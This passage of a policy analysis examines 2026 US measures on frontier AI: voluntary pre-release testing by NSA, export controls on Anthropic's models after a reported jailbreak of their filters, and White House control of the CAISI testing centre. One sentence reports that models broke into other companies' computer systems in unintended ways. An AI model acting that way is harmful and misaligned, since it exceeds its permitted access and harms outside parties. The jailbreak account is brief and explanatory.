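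The order mentions ONCD in more clauses than any other White House office, but gives it only advisory or coordinating roles. For the test and the framework, the agencies must consult the chief of staff, Susie Wiles, "through the National Cyber Director". Cairncross's office was therefore formally a channel to Wiles, who, according to Horizon, had reportedly pushed for a voluntary framework.

The order names NIST but not CAISI. It also leaves out the NEC, the State Department, the Energy Department and the intelligence director. Marco Rubio had a small part, but only as acting national security adviser.

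### One model's path to release

Suppose an American company has almost finished a model that is unusually good at finding software flaws. It plans to give the model to a few trusted partners, such as banks and software firms, on 1 March 2027, and to the public later.

The company would first ask the government whether its model is covered. It might not know whether to ask, because the threshold is classified and agencies share their assessments with developers only "as appropriate". The order does not specify which office to contact or at what stage of development.

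The NSA director would then decide whether the model is covered. Somebody has to test the model first, but the clause on government access, with its protections for trade secrets, applies only to covered models. The order does not settle the terms on which the government tests a model that may turn out not to be covered. It also sets no deadline for the director's decision and gives the company no appeal. The test measures only hacking ability, so a model that was poor at hacking but could help someone design a biological weapon would not be covered.

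If the model is covered, the company can give the government access for up to 30 days before the partners receive it. In this example, that access could start on 30 January. Press reports often wrongly count the 30 days back from public release. The order does not specify how long the partners have the model before public release.

The order requires "appropriate" rules on confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider risk, intellectual property, use and nondisclosure, but leaves their content to the framework. That leaves open which agencies get the model, and whether NSA may only test it or may also use it to look for weaknesses in foreign networks. If testers find something alarming on the twenty-ninth day, nothing in the order lets the government extend the period or make the company fix the problem.

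Next, the company and the government would choose the trusted partners together. The order gives the aims of promoting secure innovation and protecting critical infrastructure, but no selection criteria. If the company wanted to include a British bank and the government objected, the order has no rule for resolving the disagreement. The law firm Ropes & Gray points out that the choice could affect competition, since some businesses would get the most capable models before their rivals. After that, the company could release the model to the public whenever it liked.

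The company could also decline to take part at any stage, and the order sets no penalty for doing so. It could release the model on 1 March without telling the government. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns of gaps in coverage if major developers stay out, the criteria are too narrow or the review is too short to find the risks.

Companies might find it hard to decline in practice. Ropes & Gray expects those that stay out to face informal pressure and damage to their reputations as competitors join, and notes that widely adopted voluntary rules tend to become the expected standard. The government also has powers outside the order. Later in June, Commerce applied export controls to two of Anthropic's models.

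### The ban on mandatory licensing

Under clause 3(c), nothing in section 3 authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for developing or releasing AI models. An agency therefore cannot cite section 3 as authority to make a developer wait for approval. David Sacks used this clause to reassure people who feared an "FDA for AI".

The licensing clause governs only how to read section 3. It does not ban licensing or stop an agency from using powers that Congress has given it elsewhere, and Trump could amend the clause at any time. Even without the clause, section 3 could not have made licences compulsory for private companies, because an executive order cannot create new powers.

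A developer also could not enforce the clause in court, because Section 5 contains standard wording that the order creates no legal rights against the government. If an agency breached the order by keeping a model for 45 days, the developer might still have a claim under a contract or another law.

*Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (Lennett, 2026) describes opposing criticisms of the order's voluntary approach. Senator Bernie Sanders said the order "does almost nothing to protect Americans". Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, called its voluntarism a "fiction" and feared that officials would use it to gain control over other aspects of AI development. Sanders is right that the order cannot stop a release. Whether Thierer is right depends on how officials use the framework, which they have not published.

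### What changed after the May draft

The signed order is almost the same as the one Trump postponed on 21 May. *White House Releases Executive Order on AI* (Pompilio, 2026) describes it as nearly identical to a draft Politico published on 22 May. Lennett attributes the postponement to overnight pressure from Sacks, Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg, and reports that Sacks dismissed the draft as "just something doomers wanted".

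BGR found two notable differences between the draft and the final order. One is that the draft allowed the government up to 90 days of access, which the final order cut to 30. Some industry officials had wanted 14. For the imagined model above, the draft would have let government access begin on 1 December instead of 30 January. Ninety days is about half the six-month lead over Chinese developers that CAISI estimated in July. However, a review delays a release by less than its full length if the company keeps working on the model in the meantime.

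The other change added the Commerce Secretary. The draft had the agencies consult the director of NIST, while the final order has them consult the Secretary "through" that director. Both versions included NIST's experts and gave Commerce no power to decide anything, but the final order gave Secretary Howard Lutnick a formal place above those experts.

Sean Cooksey, a BGR managing director and former counsel to JD Vance, called the shorter window a minor win for the technology industry. He thought Sacks may have won the delay but lost overall, because Trump then signed practically the same document.

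The Daily Signal reported that the postponed order would have required Cairncross to design the arrangement with developers. This seems inconsistent with the leaked draft, but the outlet's sources may have been describing an earlier version.

### What NSPM-11 adds

On 5 June Trump signed a companion document, the White House's *NATIONAL SECURITY PRESIDENTIAL MEMORANDUM/NSPM-11* (2026). Whereas the executive order mostly concerns the dangers of models that companies release, the memorandum is about the AI that the military and intelligence agencies use themselves. These are its main tasks:

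| Who acts | Task | Deadline (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| War (through NSA) and the intelligence director | Write standard methods for testing AI used in national security | 3 October |
| War, Energy, the intelligence director and NSA's AI Security Center | Form partnerships with willing companies to protect advanced AI from theft and attack | 3 October |
| War, the intelligence director and NSA | Write a joint strategy for managing AI risks, with baseline security practices | 3 October |
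| War, the intelligence director and the heads of intelligence agencies | Change purchasing rules so that staff get the newest models quickly, from several suppliers | 3 October |
| OSTP and OMB | Plan computing facilities, including a range for testing AI | 3 September |
| War | Update the rules on autonomous weapons | 3 September |
| Intelligence director | Give priority to intelligence on foreign AI | None |
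| State | Write a strategy for working with allies on foreign AI threats | None |

ONCD reviews the testing methods and the joint strategy before publication. Treasury helps coordinate the strategy, a much smaller role than the executive order gives it. Trump did not address the memorandum to Commerce or the NEC.

The company partnerships overlap with CAISI's work. They may include joint exercises in attacking AI systems, and help with vetting staff, securing data centres and stopping distillation, in which a rival copies a model's abilities by training on its answers. The memorandum asks agencies to coordinate their dealings with companies only "when practicable", so a developer could end up working with CAISI, NSA and the Energy Department on similar problems.

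The memorandum also replaced President Biden's National Security Memorandum 25 of October 2024, which had made the AI Safety Institute the government's main contact for voluntary testing of frontier models. CAISI kept a similar role under instructions Lutnick issued in June 2025, but it was no longer acting on a president's instruction.

The memorandum goes further than the executive order on contracts. It says no company may be able to disable or restrict an AI system that the military depends on, and it requires agencies, as far as the law allows, to end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against its policies. Agency heads can grant exceptions of up to a year. These rules matter to a company like Anthropic, which had refused to let the military use its models for certain purposes. The memorandum does not list declining a pre-release test as a reason to cancel a contract.

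### The clearinghouse

Treasury's clearinghouse was the first of the order's new institutions to open. The White House announced it under the name GOLD EAGLE on 14 July, according to K&L Gates' *GOLD EAGLE Takes Flight* (2026). That was 12 days after the deadline for forming it.

The clearinghouse is supposed to divide up the scanning of software for flaws, confirm that reported flaws are real, decide which to fix first and get the repairs to users. Without that coordination, three companies that use AI to scan the same piece of free software may all find the same flaw and send three reports to the handful of volunteers who maintain it, while the software that runs a water plant may not be scanned at all.

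Treasury manages the project, with help from CISA and the Department of War, according to CyberScoop's *White House details ‘Gold Eagle’ clearinghouse for AI cyber threats*. Officials worked with Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute to build a platform that receives reports of flaws found with AI. A senior White House official said the government would also use closed models, including Anthropic's Mythos, to look for flaws.

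In its announcement, the White House (2026) said GOLD EAGLE had already begun collecting and ranking flaws from many industries. It did not say how many flaws GOLD EAGLE had received or how many had been repaired, so there is little public evidence yet of how well GOLD EAGLE works.

Bessent's launch statement was about protecting financial institutions, but the clearinghouse covers every critical infrastructure sector, so CISA would have been the more obvious host. In 2021, CISA helped lead a months-long effort to find and fix software containing a flaw in Log4j, a widely used free logging tool.

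The order provided no money for the clearinghouse, and the Congressional Research Service notes that Treasury did not specifically request any for fiscal year 2027. The service also warns that a large collection of sensitive information about models and cyber threats could attract attackers. The law firm Ropes & Gray advises companies to check that the information they share stays within the protections of a 2015 law on sharing cyber threats, since someone could later subpoena it.

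### The August framework

A White House official said the voluntary framework was complete by the 1 August deadline, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft. On 4 August officials went through the finished version with a larger group of companies. The group included Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and some smaller firms, according to Forlini's *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (2026).

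The companies at the meeting agreed to the arrangement, according to Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026). SiliconANGLE's *White House invites AI companies to review its new AI safety framework* (2026), citing The Information, says the meeting was with ONCD. If that is right, Cairncross's office was presenting the framework, though the order had given it only a consulting role.

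What is publicly known about the contents comes mainly from unnamed people whom officials or companies briefed. According to Axios, they said that:

- a covered frontier model is a closed model, one whose weights the developer keeps private, with state-of-the-art abilities and national security risks;
- the framework does not clearly define "state-of-the-art" or "national security risk";
- during the 30 days, the models stay in high-security environments, with limits on employees' access and detailed logs of who uses them;
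- officials from several parts of the administration carry out the review;
- companies should submit versions close to the ones they plan to release.

If these accounts are accurate, the framework resolves some of the questions in the imagined case above, including when to submit a model and how to guard it, but it also changes the order's definition. The order refers only to a model's "advanced cyber capabilities" and does not distinguish between open and closed models.

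The framework's most consequential choice is to leave out open models. Testing before release matters more for these models because nobody can recall weights that thousands of people have downloaded, whereas the developer of a closed model can withdraw it or add safeguards if someone discovers a danger later. Supporters of the exclusion could reply that a federal review might drive users to Chinese open models, which the framework cannot reach. That is a reason to keep the review short and voluntary, but developers of open models would still benefit from being able to request one.

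CAISI's role is unclear. Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework* reported that the framework would probably mirror evaluations already under way. By then, the government had worked with OpenAI before the release of GPT-5.6 on 9 July, and Google had given the government early access to 3.5 Flash Cyber. Two unnamed sources told Transformer in July that CAISI was still testing frontier models as it always had. These reports suggest that CAISI continued to do some of the technical work, while NSA's director had the formal authority to decide and a wider group of officials took part in the review.

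### Secret rules and an intelligence agency

The White House chose not to publish the framework, although the order classifies only the test and the threshold. An official told Axios that just because something is unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast" it to everyone. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations objected to "secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology.

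Keeping the framework secret puts companies that have not seen it at a disadvantage, since a start-up might have to decide whether to volunteer for the process without having read its terms. In September, more than 25 organisations from the left and right asked the White House to publish the framework, arguing that it favours the biggest developers. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reports that officials had largely left smaller and open-source companies out of the preview.

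Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that it was unclear whether any foreign government could be a trusted partner. On 13 October, with the framework still unpublished, Conner (2026) asked in *The Many Open Questions* whether it prevents developers from sharing models with foreign governments. Such a restriction could affect Britain's AI Security Institute, which has tested American models before release.

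The government has a reasonable case for keeping the test itself secret. If developers knew the questions, they could train a model to score below the threshold, and a detailed list of dangerous hacking skills might help attackers. NSA is also better placed than a civilian agency to judge how a model's abilities compare with those of real attackers. These arguments do not apply to the rules on confidentiality, deadlines or choosing partners, which the government could publish without revealing the test.

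The order's text also makes the choice of NSA harder to defend. The agency's director can use secret criteria without public comment or a published explanation, and does not have to consult NIST, whose staff have more experience testing commercial models. Ropes & Gray adds that foreign developers may hesitate to hand a model to an American spy agency. NSA also has a possible conflict of interest, because it exploits flaws in foreign systems as well as protecting American ones, and a model that finds flaws is useful for both. The order leaves the limits on NSA's use of submitted models to an unpublished document.

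Some of these problems could be fixed without moving the decision elsewhere. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) argues that people should not have to accept what AI produces on "institutional faith", without evidence they can verify. Applied to section 3, that could mean publishing, in general terms, the reasons for a designation, or letting another agency check the test. OpenAI and others would go further and give evaluations to a civilian agency.

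### The September pledges

Over the summer, models from OpenAI and Anthropic broke into other companies' computer systems. The order was poorly suited to this problem because its test measures what a model could do for a hacker, whereas these models acted in ways their developers had not intended. Some of the break-ins happened during the developers' own tests, and a review shortly before release would come too late to prevent those.

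On 29 September Trump and the heads of leading technology companies announced the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the one-page document, according to *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026). The accord calls for "four layers of controls and auditing", including outside evaluators and oversight by independent boards.

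The signatories agreed to work with independent auditors to check whether their systems behave as their designers intended. They also promised to work to ensure that their AI tools do not "hack or access technical systems in unintended ways", according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026).

The accord covers a wider range of failures than the executive order but has even less force. Trump called it "morally binding", meaning a company can break it without legal consequences. It also leaves much of the checking to auditors and company boards, while the order at least gives government experts a chance to examine a model. An auditor's independence depends on who picks it, who pays it and whether it can publish its findings.

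Trump said at the time that he was considering a ten-person board to police AI safety. Sacks described the accord as the companies "accepting responsibility" for safety. Amodei, who signed it for Anthropic, called it only "a start". The document refers vaguely to future "laws or regulations".

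## Commerce's export controls on Anthropic's models in June 2026

On 12 June 2026, ten days after Trump signed an order that disclaimed mandatory licensing, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told Anthropic that it needed a licence to give any foreigner access to its two newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic had no reliable way to tell which users were foreign, so it switched both models off for everyone that night. Fable did not return until 1 July. The US government had never before used export controls to restrict access to an AI model.

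### Amazon's warning

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that they are the same underlying model with different protections. Fable 5, the public version, had filters to block dangerous hacking requests. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and only a few trusted partners could use it, for defensive work.

Some national security officials already distrusted Anthropic. The administration had approved the company's list of 111 organisations that would get an earlier version of Mythos. Anthropic then said it had added about 50 more, reportedly including a South Korean telecoms company that officials suspected of ties to China. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) cites a Washington Post report that the NSA was pressing for emergency export controls before Fable came out.

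A warning from Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, triggered the controls. Amazon's researchers had found a way to get past Fable's filters and told Anthropic. On 11 June Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the problem to White House officials during a call about something else. They encouraged him to tell Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, which he did that day, adding that he was worried about the hacking abilities of every lab's frontier models. This account comes from two unnamed sources familiar with Amazon. At least five other companies also called senior officials, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

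The two sides disagree about what happened the next day. An official told Axios that the administration spent hours early on Friday trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw Fable. A source at Anthropic said the government called at 1 p.m., gave the company 90 minutes to take down both models and would not explain the threat. Lutnick's letter arrived at 5:21 p.m., and users had lost access by about 10 p.m.

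Lutnick's letter required "an individually-validated license" before Anthropic exported either model or shared it with any "foreign person", according to News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). The requirement applied "until further notice" and covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. Lutnick cited the risk that military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia would use the models, and threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties", according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026).

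### How serious was the flaw?

David Sacks, defending the administration, said the jailbreak made a "cyber weapon" usable and that Anthropic had refused to fix it or pull the model. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) describes a much milder incident, in which someone asked Fable to read a codebase and fix its flaws, and it found a few minor, already known ones.

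Anthropic later acknowledged that in one case Fable had also written code showing how to exploit a flaw. When the company ran the same tasks on weaker models, several, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same flaws. Every model it tested could write the exploit.

If Anthropic's tests were right, a foreign spy agency could have got everything in Amazon's report from Kimi. Anthropic had a strong interest in that result, but some outsiders agreed. Anthropic showed Amazon's report to Katie Moussouris, a security executive, who told Axios that the government's response seemed "way out of line". More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed a letter supporting the company.

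Officials may have been more worried about what else a jailbreak might unlock than about those particular flaws. One official told Axios that no other company's model was as dangerous as Mythos. Anthropic says the technique never gave access to Mythos's unusual abilities.

### How Anthropic got its models back

Anthropic's technical staff met officials at Commerce and National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross on 15 June, while Lutnick was on his way to the G7 summit in France. The talks had stalled by the next day, according to Herrera and Nolan.

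On 26 June Lutnick eased the controls with a second letter, which let Anthropic give Mythos 5 to a list of approved organisations, including their foreign employees, and to its own foreign staff. Fable remained restricted. Lutnick kept the right to change the list "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). He withdrew the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable became available again the next day.

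In the meantime, Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time, but also blocks a larger number of harmless coding requests. Anthropic promised the government earlier access to its most capable models and their safeguards. It also promised to provide computing power for government tests, and staff to work alongside the testers. The June order had only invited companies to cooperate in this way.

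### How a letter can bind one company

Commerce's power to control exports comes from the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) usually restricts a technology by publishing a rule, but it can also notify a single company, in an "is informed" letter, that a particular export now needs a licence. The letter takes effect immediately and without public comment. Commerce has used such letters fairly regularly to restrict chip sales to China, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*. Wilfully disobeying an order issued under the act is a crime.

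Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies 15 C.F.R. § 744.22(b) as one of the two provisions that Lutnick cited. This regulation lets BIS require a licence when there is an "unacceptable risk" that an item will reach military intelligence users in certain countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela. Lutnick's letter, however, covered the whole world, including allies such as Britain.

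The other provision, 50 U.S.C. § 4817(b)(1), concerns emerging technologies. It allows interim controls, "such as by informing a person that a license is required" (FindLaw). However, it applies to technologies the government has identified through a process that includes public notice and comment. On 18 June, four House members, two from each party, asked Lutnick whether Commerce had followed that process (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026).

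The letter could cover people inside the United States because of the "deemed export" rule, which treats releasing controlled technology to a foreigner in the country as exporting it to that person's home country. For example, if Anthropic gave a Canadian engineer in San Francisco a copy of a controlled model's weights, that would count as an export to Canada. The rule does not apply to permanent residents.

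It is much less clear that typing a question into Fable counts as an export. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, sets out three things that Commerce might have been trying to control:

| What Commerce might control | Whom this would affect | Main legal difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| The model's weights | Foreign employees who handle them | Ordinary users never receive the weights |
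| Dangerous answers, such as attack code | Foreign users who get past the filters | The letter restricted whole models, not particular answers |
| Any use of the model | Every foreign user | BIS has not treated remote use of software as an export |

The letter appears to control any use, which is the broadest approach. Mayer Brown points to three BIS opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, that treat remote use of software as outside export controls as long as the user receives no underlying technology or source code. In January the House passed a bill to let BIS regulate remote access, which suggests that many members thought BIS lacked that power.

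Commerce could reply that a foreign company can copy some of a model's abilities by training another model on its answers. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds this unconvincing because the deemed-export rule exempts compiled software, even though an expert can sometimes reconstruct its source code. If that possibility does not make sharing the software an export, it is hard to see why the possibility of copying a model should make access to the model an export.

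Anthropic had few quick ways to challenge the letter. It could apply for a licence or negotiate. Commerce's regulations generally allow an appeal to Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary who runs BIS and works for Lutnick. A restriction stays in force during the appeal unless Kessler suspends it. The 2018 act also exempts export-control decisions from the law that people normally use to challenge agencies in court, though a company can still argue that officials exceeded their powers or violated the Constitution.

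Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June. It dropped the case after Anthropic restored access, according to *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026) by Spencer Fane, the firm that represented Legion. No court ruled on Commerce's theory.

### Why Commerce could act when others could not

Trump's June order had given Commerce only a consulting role, and neither it nor NSPM-11 gave BIS a role, as Horizon notes. But the order's testing process was voluntary and did not yet exist, whereas BIS could already impose export controls that would bind a developer the same day.

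Bessent received Amazon's complaint, but Treasury's powers were poorly suited to acting on it. The closest was its sanctions authority, which, according to Harvard Law Review, is an even weaker legal basis than export controls. Congress has exempted "informational materials" from that authority, and Treasury has no direct equivalent of the "is informed" letter. The NSA had reportedly wanted export controls for some time, but it could not impose them either.

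Lutnick did not need the other departments to agree. The State, Defense and Energy departments review applications for export licences, but Kessler told a House committee in July that these letters do not require their formal approval. S&P Global (2026) reported that this letter had not gone through interagency review.

Kessler's testimony also shows how Commerce divides the work between BIS, which can forbid an export, and CAISI, which can only test. When a lawmaker pressed him on whether BIS had analyzed the models itself, Kessler said that was CAISI's job. He insisted that the decision "wasn't based on a phone call", but his reported answers do not make clear whether CAISI had examined the jailbreak before Lutnick signed the letter.

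Chris Fall, then CAISI's director, afterwards held technical meetings in Washington, according to Axios. Anthropic said CAISI's researchers tested Fable's filters from before and after the fix and agreed that both were "extraordinarily strong". If that is a fair account of their view, Commerce's own experts thought well of the safeguards that Lutnick had considered too weak, but Anthropic had an interest in presenting their view favourably.

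### Proper use of the law, or licensing by another route?

Dilyn Loveless, an export lawyer, makes the best case for the government in *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension*. Loveless points out that export controls have long covered software and other intangible technology, and that a frontier model is the kind of product they exist to govern. If officials believed that foreigners could unlock dangerous hacking abilities, the cautious response was to stop access first and argue about the technical details later. Rozenshtein called the legal framework "facially plausible", although he thought the facts were murky. He was a law professor at the time and has since joined Anthropic, according to Lawfare.

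Charlie Bullock, a researcher at the legal think tank LawAI, told Herrera and Nolan that the letter was on "very shaky legal ground", partly because courts have treated published computer code as protected speech. R Street's *The Fable Fiasco* argues that export controls work only where there are physical chokepoints, such as shipments that inspectors can trace by serial number.

Lutnick's letter did not breach the order's no-licensing clause, because it relied on a separate law. In practice, though, Anthropic needed a government licence to offer its product. Kessler warned in his testimony that BIS has "tools at our disposal" to restrict models whose developers ignore the order's voluntary process, a threat that makes the process less voluntary.

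OpenAI limited the release of its next model, GPT-5.6, without receiving such a letter. On 26 June it released the model to a small group of vetted partners at the government's request, according to Mayer Brown and Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*. OpenAI described this as a short-term step.

Two and a half weeks before Lutnick's letter, just after Trump postponed the order, Frazier and Rozenshtein (2026) warned in *AI Governance by Phone Call* that without an orderly process the White House would improvise under pressure, which they called "a recipe for overreach". Trump later signed the order, but the testing framework was not due until August, so officials had no agreed procedure to follow when Amazon called. Even if the framework had been finished, it was voluntary and could not have made Anthropic withdraw Fable.

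Commerce's legal case is strongest for the weights, which are plainly technology, and weakest for the worldwide ban on using the models. Mayer Brown suggests that BIS could instead publish a technical threshold that applies to every developer. Kessler, speaking about rules in general, told the committee that he did not think more regulation "equates to more national security".

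## How the White House took closer control of CAISI

Lutnick used his own department's powers to impose the export controls on Anthropic. Over the same months, the White House was taking closer control of CAISI, the department's testing centre. Details of the change came out piece by piece, mostly from unnamed officials. In June Senator Ted Budd (2026), a North Carolina Republican, wrote to two White House officials about a reported instruction to CAISI to stop publishing its findings. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed an October story by the news site The Information, and ABC News carried an Associated Press (AP) investigation in November.

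| Date (2026) | Reported step | Source | Did the government confirm it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| April | CAISI's new director, Collin Burns, loses the job within days | Goldman, citing unnamed officials on the reason; AP | Partly: Commerce publicly named a successor |
| About mid-April | Lutnick invites Michael Kratsios and Sean Cairncross to co-manage CAISI | A senior Commerce official, in The Information via Reuters | No: Reuters could not immediately reach Commerce or the White House |
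| End of April | Chris Fall becomes director | A Commerce spokesperson, in Goldman | Yes |
| By 9 June | CAISI receives an instruction to stop publishing findings | A Wall Street Journal report that Budd cites | Unclear |
| July | Fall resigns, and NIST's director, Arvind Raman, becomes acting head | Bennet; AP | Unclear, but both outlets report it as fact |
| 12 October | The White House plans to move three senior CAISI officials there | A White House official, in The Information via Reuters | Only through that unnamed official |
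| 8 November | CAISI officials have been asked to report informally to a White House office | Two former officials, in AP's story | No: the White House did not answer specific questions about CAISI |

### Three leaders in four months

Burns came to CAISI from Anthropic's technical staff. Unnamed Trump administration officials complained to reporters that nobody had told them about the appointment, according to Goldman. Burns's previous employer may also have been a problem, since Anthropic was fighting the Pentagon in court at the time.

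Fall was a more conventional choice. He was an Energy Department official in the first Trump administration, then spent nearly four years as a vice president at MITRE, a non-profit that does technology research. A Commerce spokesperson praised his "scientific leadership". Fall stayed only until July.

Lutnick's reported invitation came around the time of Burns's dismissal. The Information wrote on 12 October that the invitation had happened six months earlier, which is too vague to show whether it came before or after the dismissal. If it came after, Lutnick may have been trying to calm White House officials who felt left out. Kratsios runs the White House science office, OSTP, and Cairncross was then National Cyber Director.

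Cabinet secretaries rarely offer outsiders a share in running part of a department. "Co-manage" suggests much more than the right to be consulted, which is what presidents usually give other offices. The claim comes from a senior Commerce official, who had reason to make the department look cooperative because a White House official in the same story blamed it for poor coordination.

Budd's letter gives the claim some support. The senator addressed it to Cairncross and Kratsios and asked them to let CAISI continue its work. Lutnick, whose department includes CAISI, was only one of five officials copied. So by late June, at least one Republican senator thought the White House was making the decisions about CAISI.

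### The halt to publication

The Wall Street Journal article that Budd cites, "White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow", appeared on 9 June, a week after Trump signed Executive Order 14409. The order made the new test of models' hacking ability classified, but it did not tell CAISI to stop publishing its own unclassified work.

Security is mainly a reason to leave some details out of a report, rather than to withhold the whole report. Criminals could use a detailed account of what a model can hack to choose which model to use, and a developer might use it to guess where the government has set its secret threshold. CAISI's reports on Chinese models had given scores and general descriptions without including working attacks.

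The halt was also incomplete, at least at first. CAISI published its assessment of the Chinese model GLM-5.2 in July. On 23 July, more than six weeks after the Journal's report, CAISI and Britain's AI Security Institute published preliminary results on another Chinese model, Kimi K3. Officials may have exempted Chinese models, or the instruction may have been looser than the early reports suggested. By November, AP was reporting that CAISI had stopped publishing its research.

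An exemption for Chinese models would have suited the administration. Reports on those models mostly showed American companies in the lead, whereas a report on an American model could embarrass its developer or lead to calls for a delay. But the exemption would have made CAISI look less neutral, since the public would have seen the weaknesses of Chinese models in much more detail than those of American ones.

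By May 2026, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations but had released detailed findings on only a few. The halt ended this small but useful supply of public evidence, though CAISI's testers could still give their findings to developers and other agencies.

When CAISI does not publish its work, the public learns about it from others. Anthropic reported what CAISI's researchers thought of Fable's filters, and Scale AI reported how models had performed on DualChem. Both companies had a commercial interest in how readers understood the results.

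### What Congress asked

In a letter friendly to the administration, Senator Budd praised the NSA's expertise in cybersecurity and agreed with the effort to protect critical infrastructure. He argued that CAISI could work alongside the NSA, and that by publishing its findings it helped other researchers and warned American businesses away from unsafe Chinese models. He wanted its research published "to the extent possible", which left room for officials to withhold findings if they could justify doing so.

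Budd did not ask who gave the instruction or why, and he set no deadline for a reply. It is unclear whether Cairncross or Kratsios answered.

In August, Congress began asking why CAISI had suddenly stopped releasing its reports on how safely AI systems were performing, according to AP. It is also unclear what answer, if any, Congress received. By then OpenAI, whose models CAISI tests, had urged policymakers to give CAISI more money and support.

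When Democrats take control of both chambers in January 2027, their committee chairs will be able to seek an answer by calling hearings and subpoenaing documents. The administration could still refuse to hand over classified material or claim that advice to the president is privileged.

### What a reporting line changes

Formally, CAISI's director reports to the director of NIST, who reports to Lutnick. Raman has held both director posts since July, so CAISI has had no full-time director. Under the plan that The Information described, three senior CAISI officials would report to Kratsios and Cairncross. The officials' names are not public. It is also not publicly known whether they would change employers or work at the White House on loan from Commerce, a common arrangement in Washington.

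Neither Kratsios nor Cairncross had legal power over Commerce staff. Lutnick, as commerce secretary, has that power and can tell staff to take direction from the White House. He or a later secretary could also withdraw that instruction, though doing so would probably cause a conflict with the president's advisers.

If CAISI tested an unreleased American model and found that it could write working attacks on hospital software, the testers would normally tell Raman, who would tell Lutnick, who would decide when to inform the White House. With a direct line, the White House could know the same day, perhaps before Lutnick.

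An official who hears first has more time to act and a better chance of influencing what others do. White House staff could call the company, warn the agencies that help hospitals or ask the NSA for a second opinion. Lutnick would have less freedom to act alone, as he did against Anthropic in June.

A direct line also makes it easier to hold back results. A White House official could ask CAISI to delay them until after a product launch or a summit, and staff who report to that official would find it hard to refuse. An informal request may leave no written record for Congress or a journalist to find. NIST's leaders could object, but might not hear about the request in time.

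The effect on priorities could be even larger because CAISI is so small. If the White House wants a quick test of a new Chinese model, the testers may have to postpone work on an American one. By setting priorities, officials could change what CAISI learns without interfering with any individual result.

Commerce would keep some powers. CAISI gets its money through NIST's budget, and developers have their agreements with CAISI, which is part of NIST. Developers would also still take part voluntarily. Some might share less if they feared that political officials would use their test results against them, while others might share more in the hope that good results would reach people close to Trump.

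### Political influence or better coordination?

Critics of the arrangement told AP they worried the White House could politicise decisions affecting issues from cybersecurity to biological weapons. They feared officials might alter CAISI's findings or play them down to please the technology industry. Caroline Siegel Singh of the Federation of American Scientists said she hoped "nonpartisan or bipartisan technocratic experts" could make policy on such powerful technology.

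Playing down findings is the more likely of these dangers. To alter a result, an official would need the cooperation of testers who know the real figure, and the developer might know it too. Leaving a report unpublished is much easier, and the Journal reported that officials had already told CAISI to do that. There is no comparable public evidence that anyone has changed a result.

CAISI was also less independent than the critics' argument suggests. Lutnick gave it its mandate and used its DeepSeek results to promote American AI, although AP calls it an independent division of Commerce. The new arrangement therefore puts CAISI under the influence of several political appointees instead of one. CAISI mainly loses the protection of NIST, a scientific agency that stood between the testers and the politicians.

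The White House says it took closer control because coordination with Commerce had failed. The unnamed official told The Information that these problems showed CAISI's leaders needed to be closer to where the White House makes decisions about AI. Reuters reports that CAISI has a part in the administration's framework for testing frontier models before release. Slow communication could therefore leave officials without results when they need them.

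This explanation is plausible. Officials said they had not known about Burns's appointment, and Commerce put export controls on Anthropic's models without an interagency review. But these were failures by Commerce's leaders, and it is less clear that changing whom CAISI's staff report to was the right response. Lutnick could have agreed to share results with the White House within a day and to consult it before appointing a director. The plan would also give a tiny centre more bosses, which can create new coordination problems.

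Some people told AP that closeness to Trump could give CAISI more prominence and perhaps more money. The argument about prominence is stronger because nobody has a legal duty to act on CAISI's findings, so it matters whether those findings reach someone who can. More money depends on Congress, and the administration had already asked for a larger CAISI budget while Commerce still controlled the centre.

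AP compares CAISI with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, which crashes cars into walls, shares the results with the public and sets national safety standards. That agency belongs to a cabinet department run by a political appointee, so an agency can be under political supervision and still publish its results. But publishing is an established part of the highway agency's job, while CAISI needs its superiors' permission to publish.

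### The Super Intelligence Force

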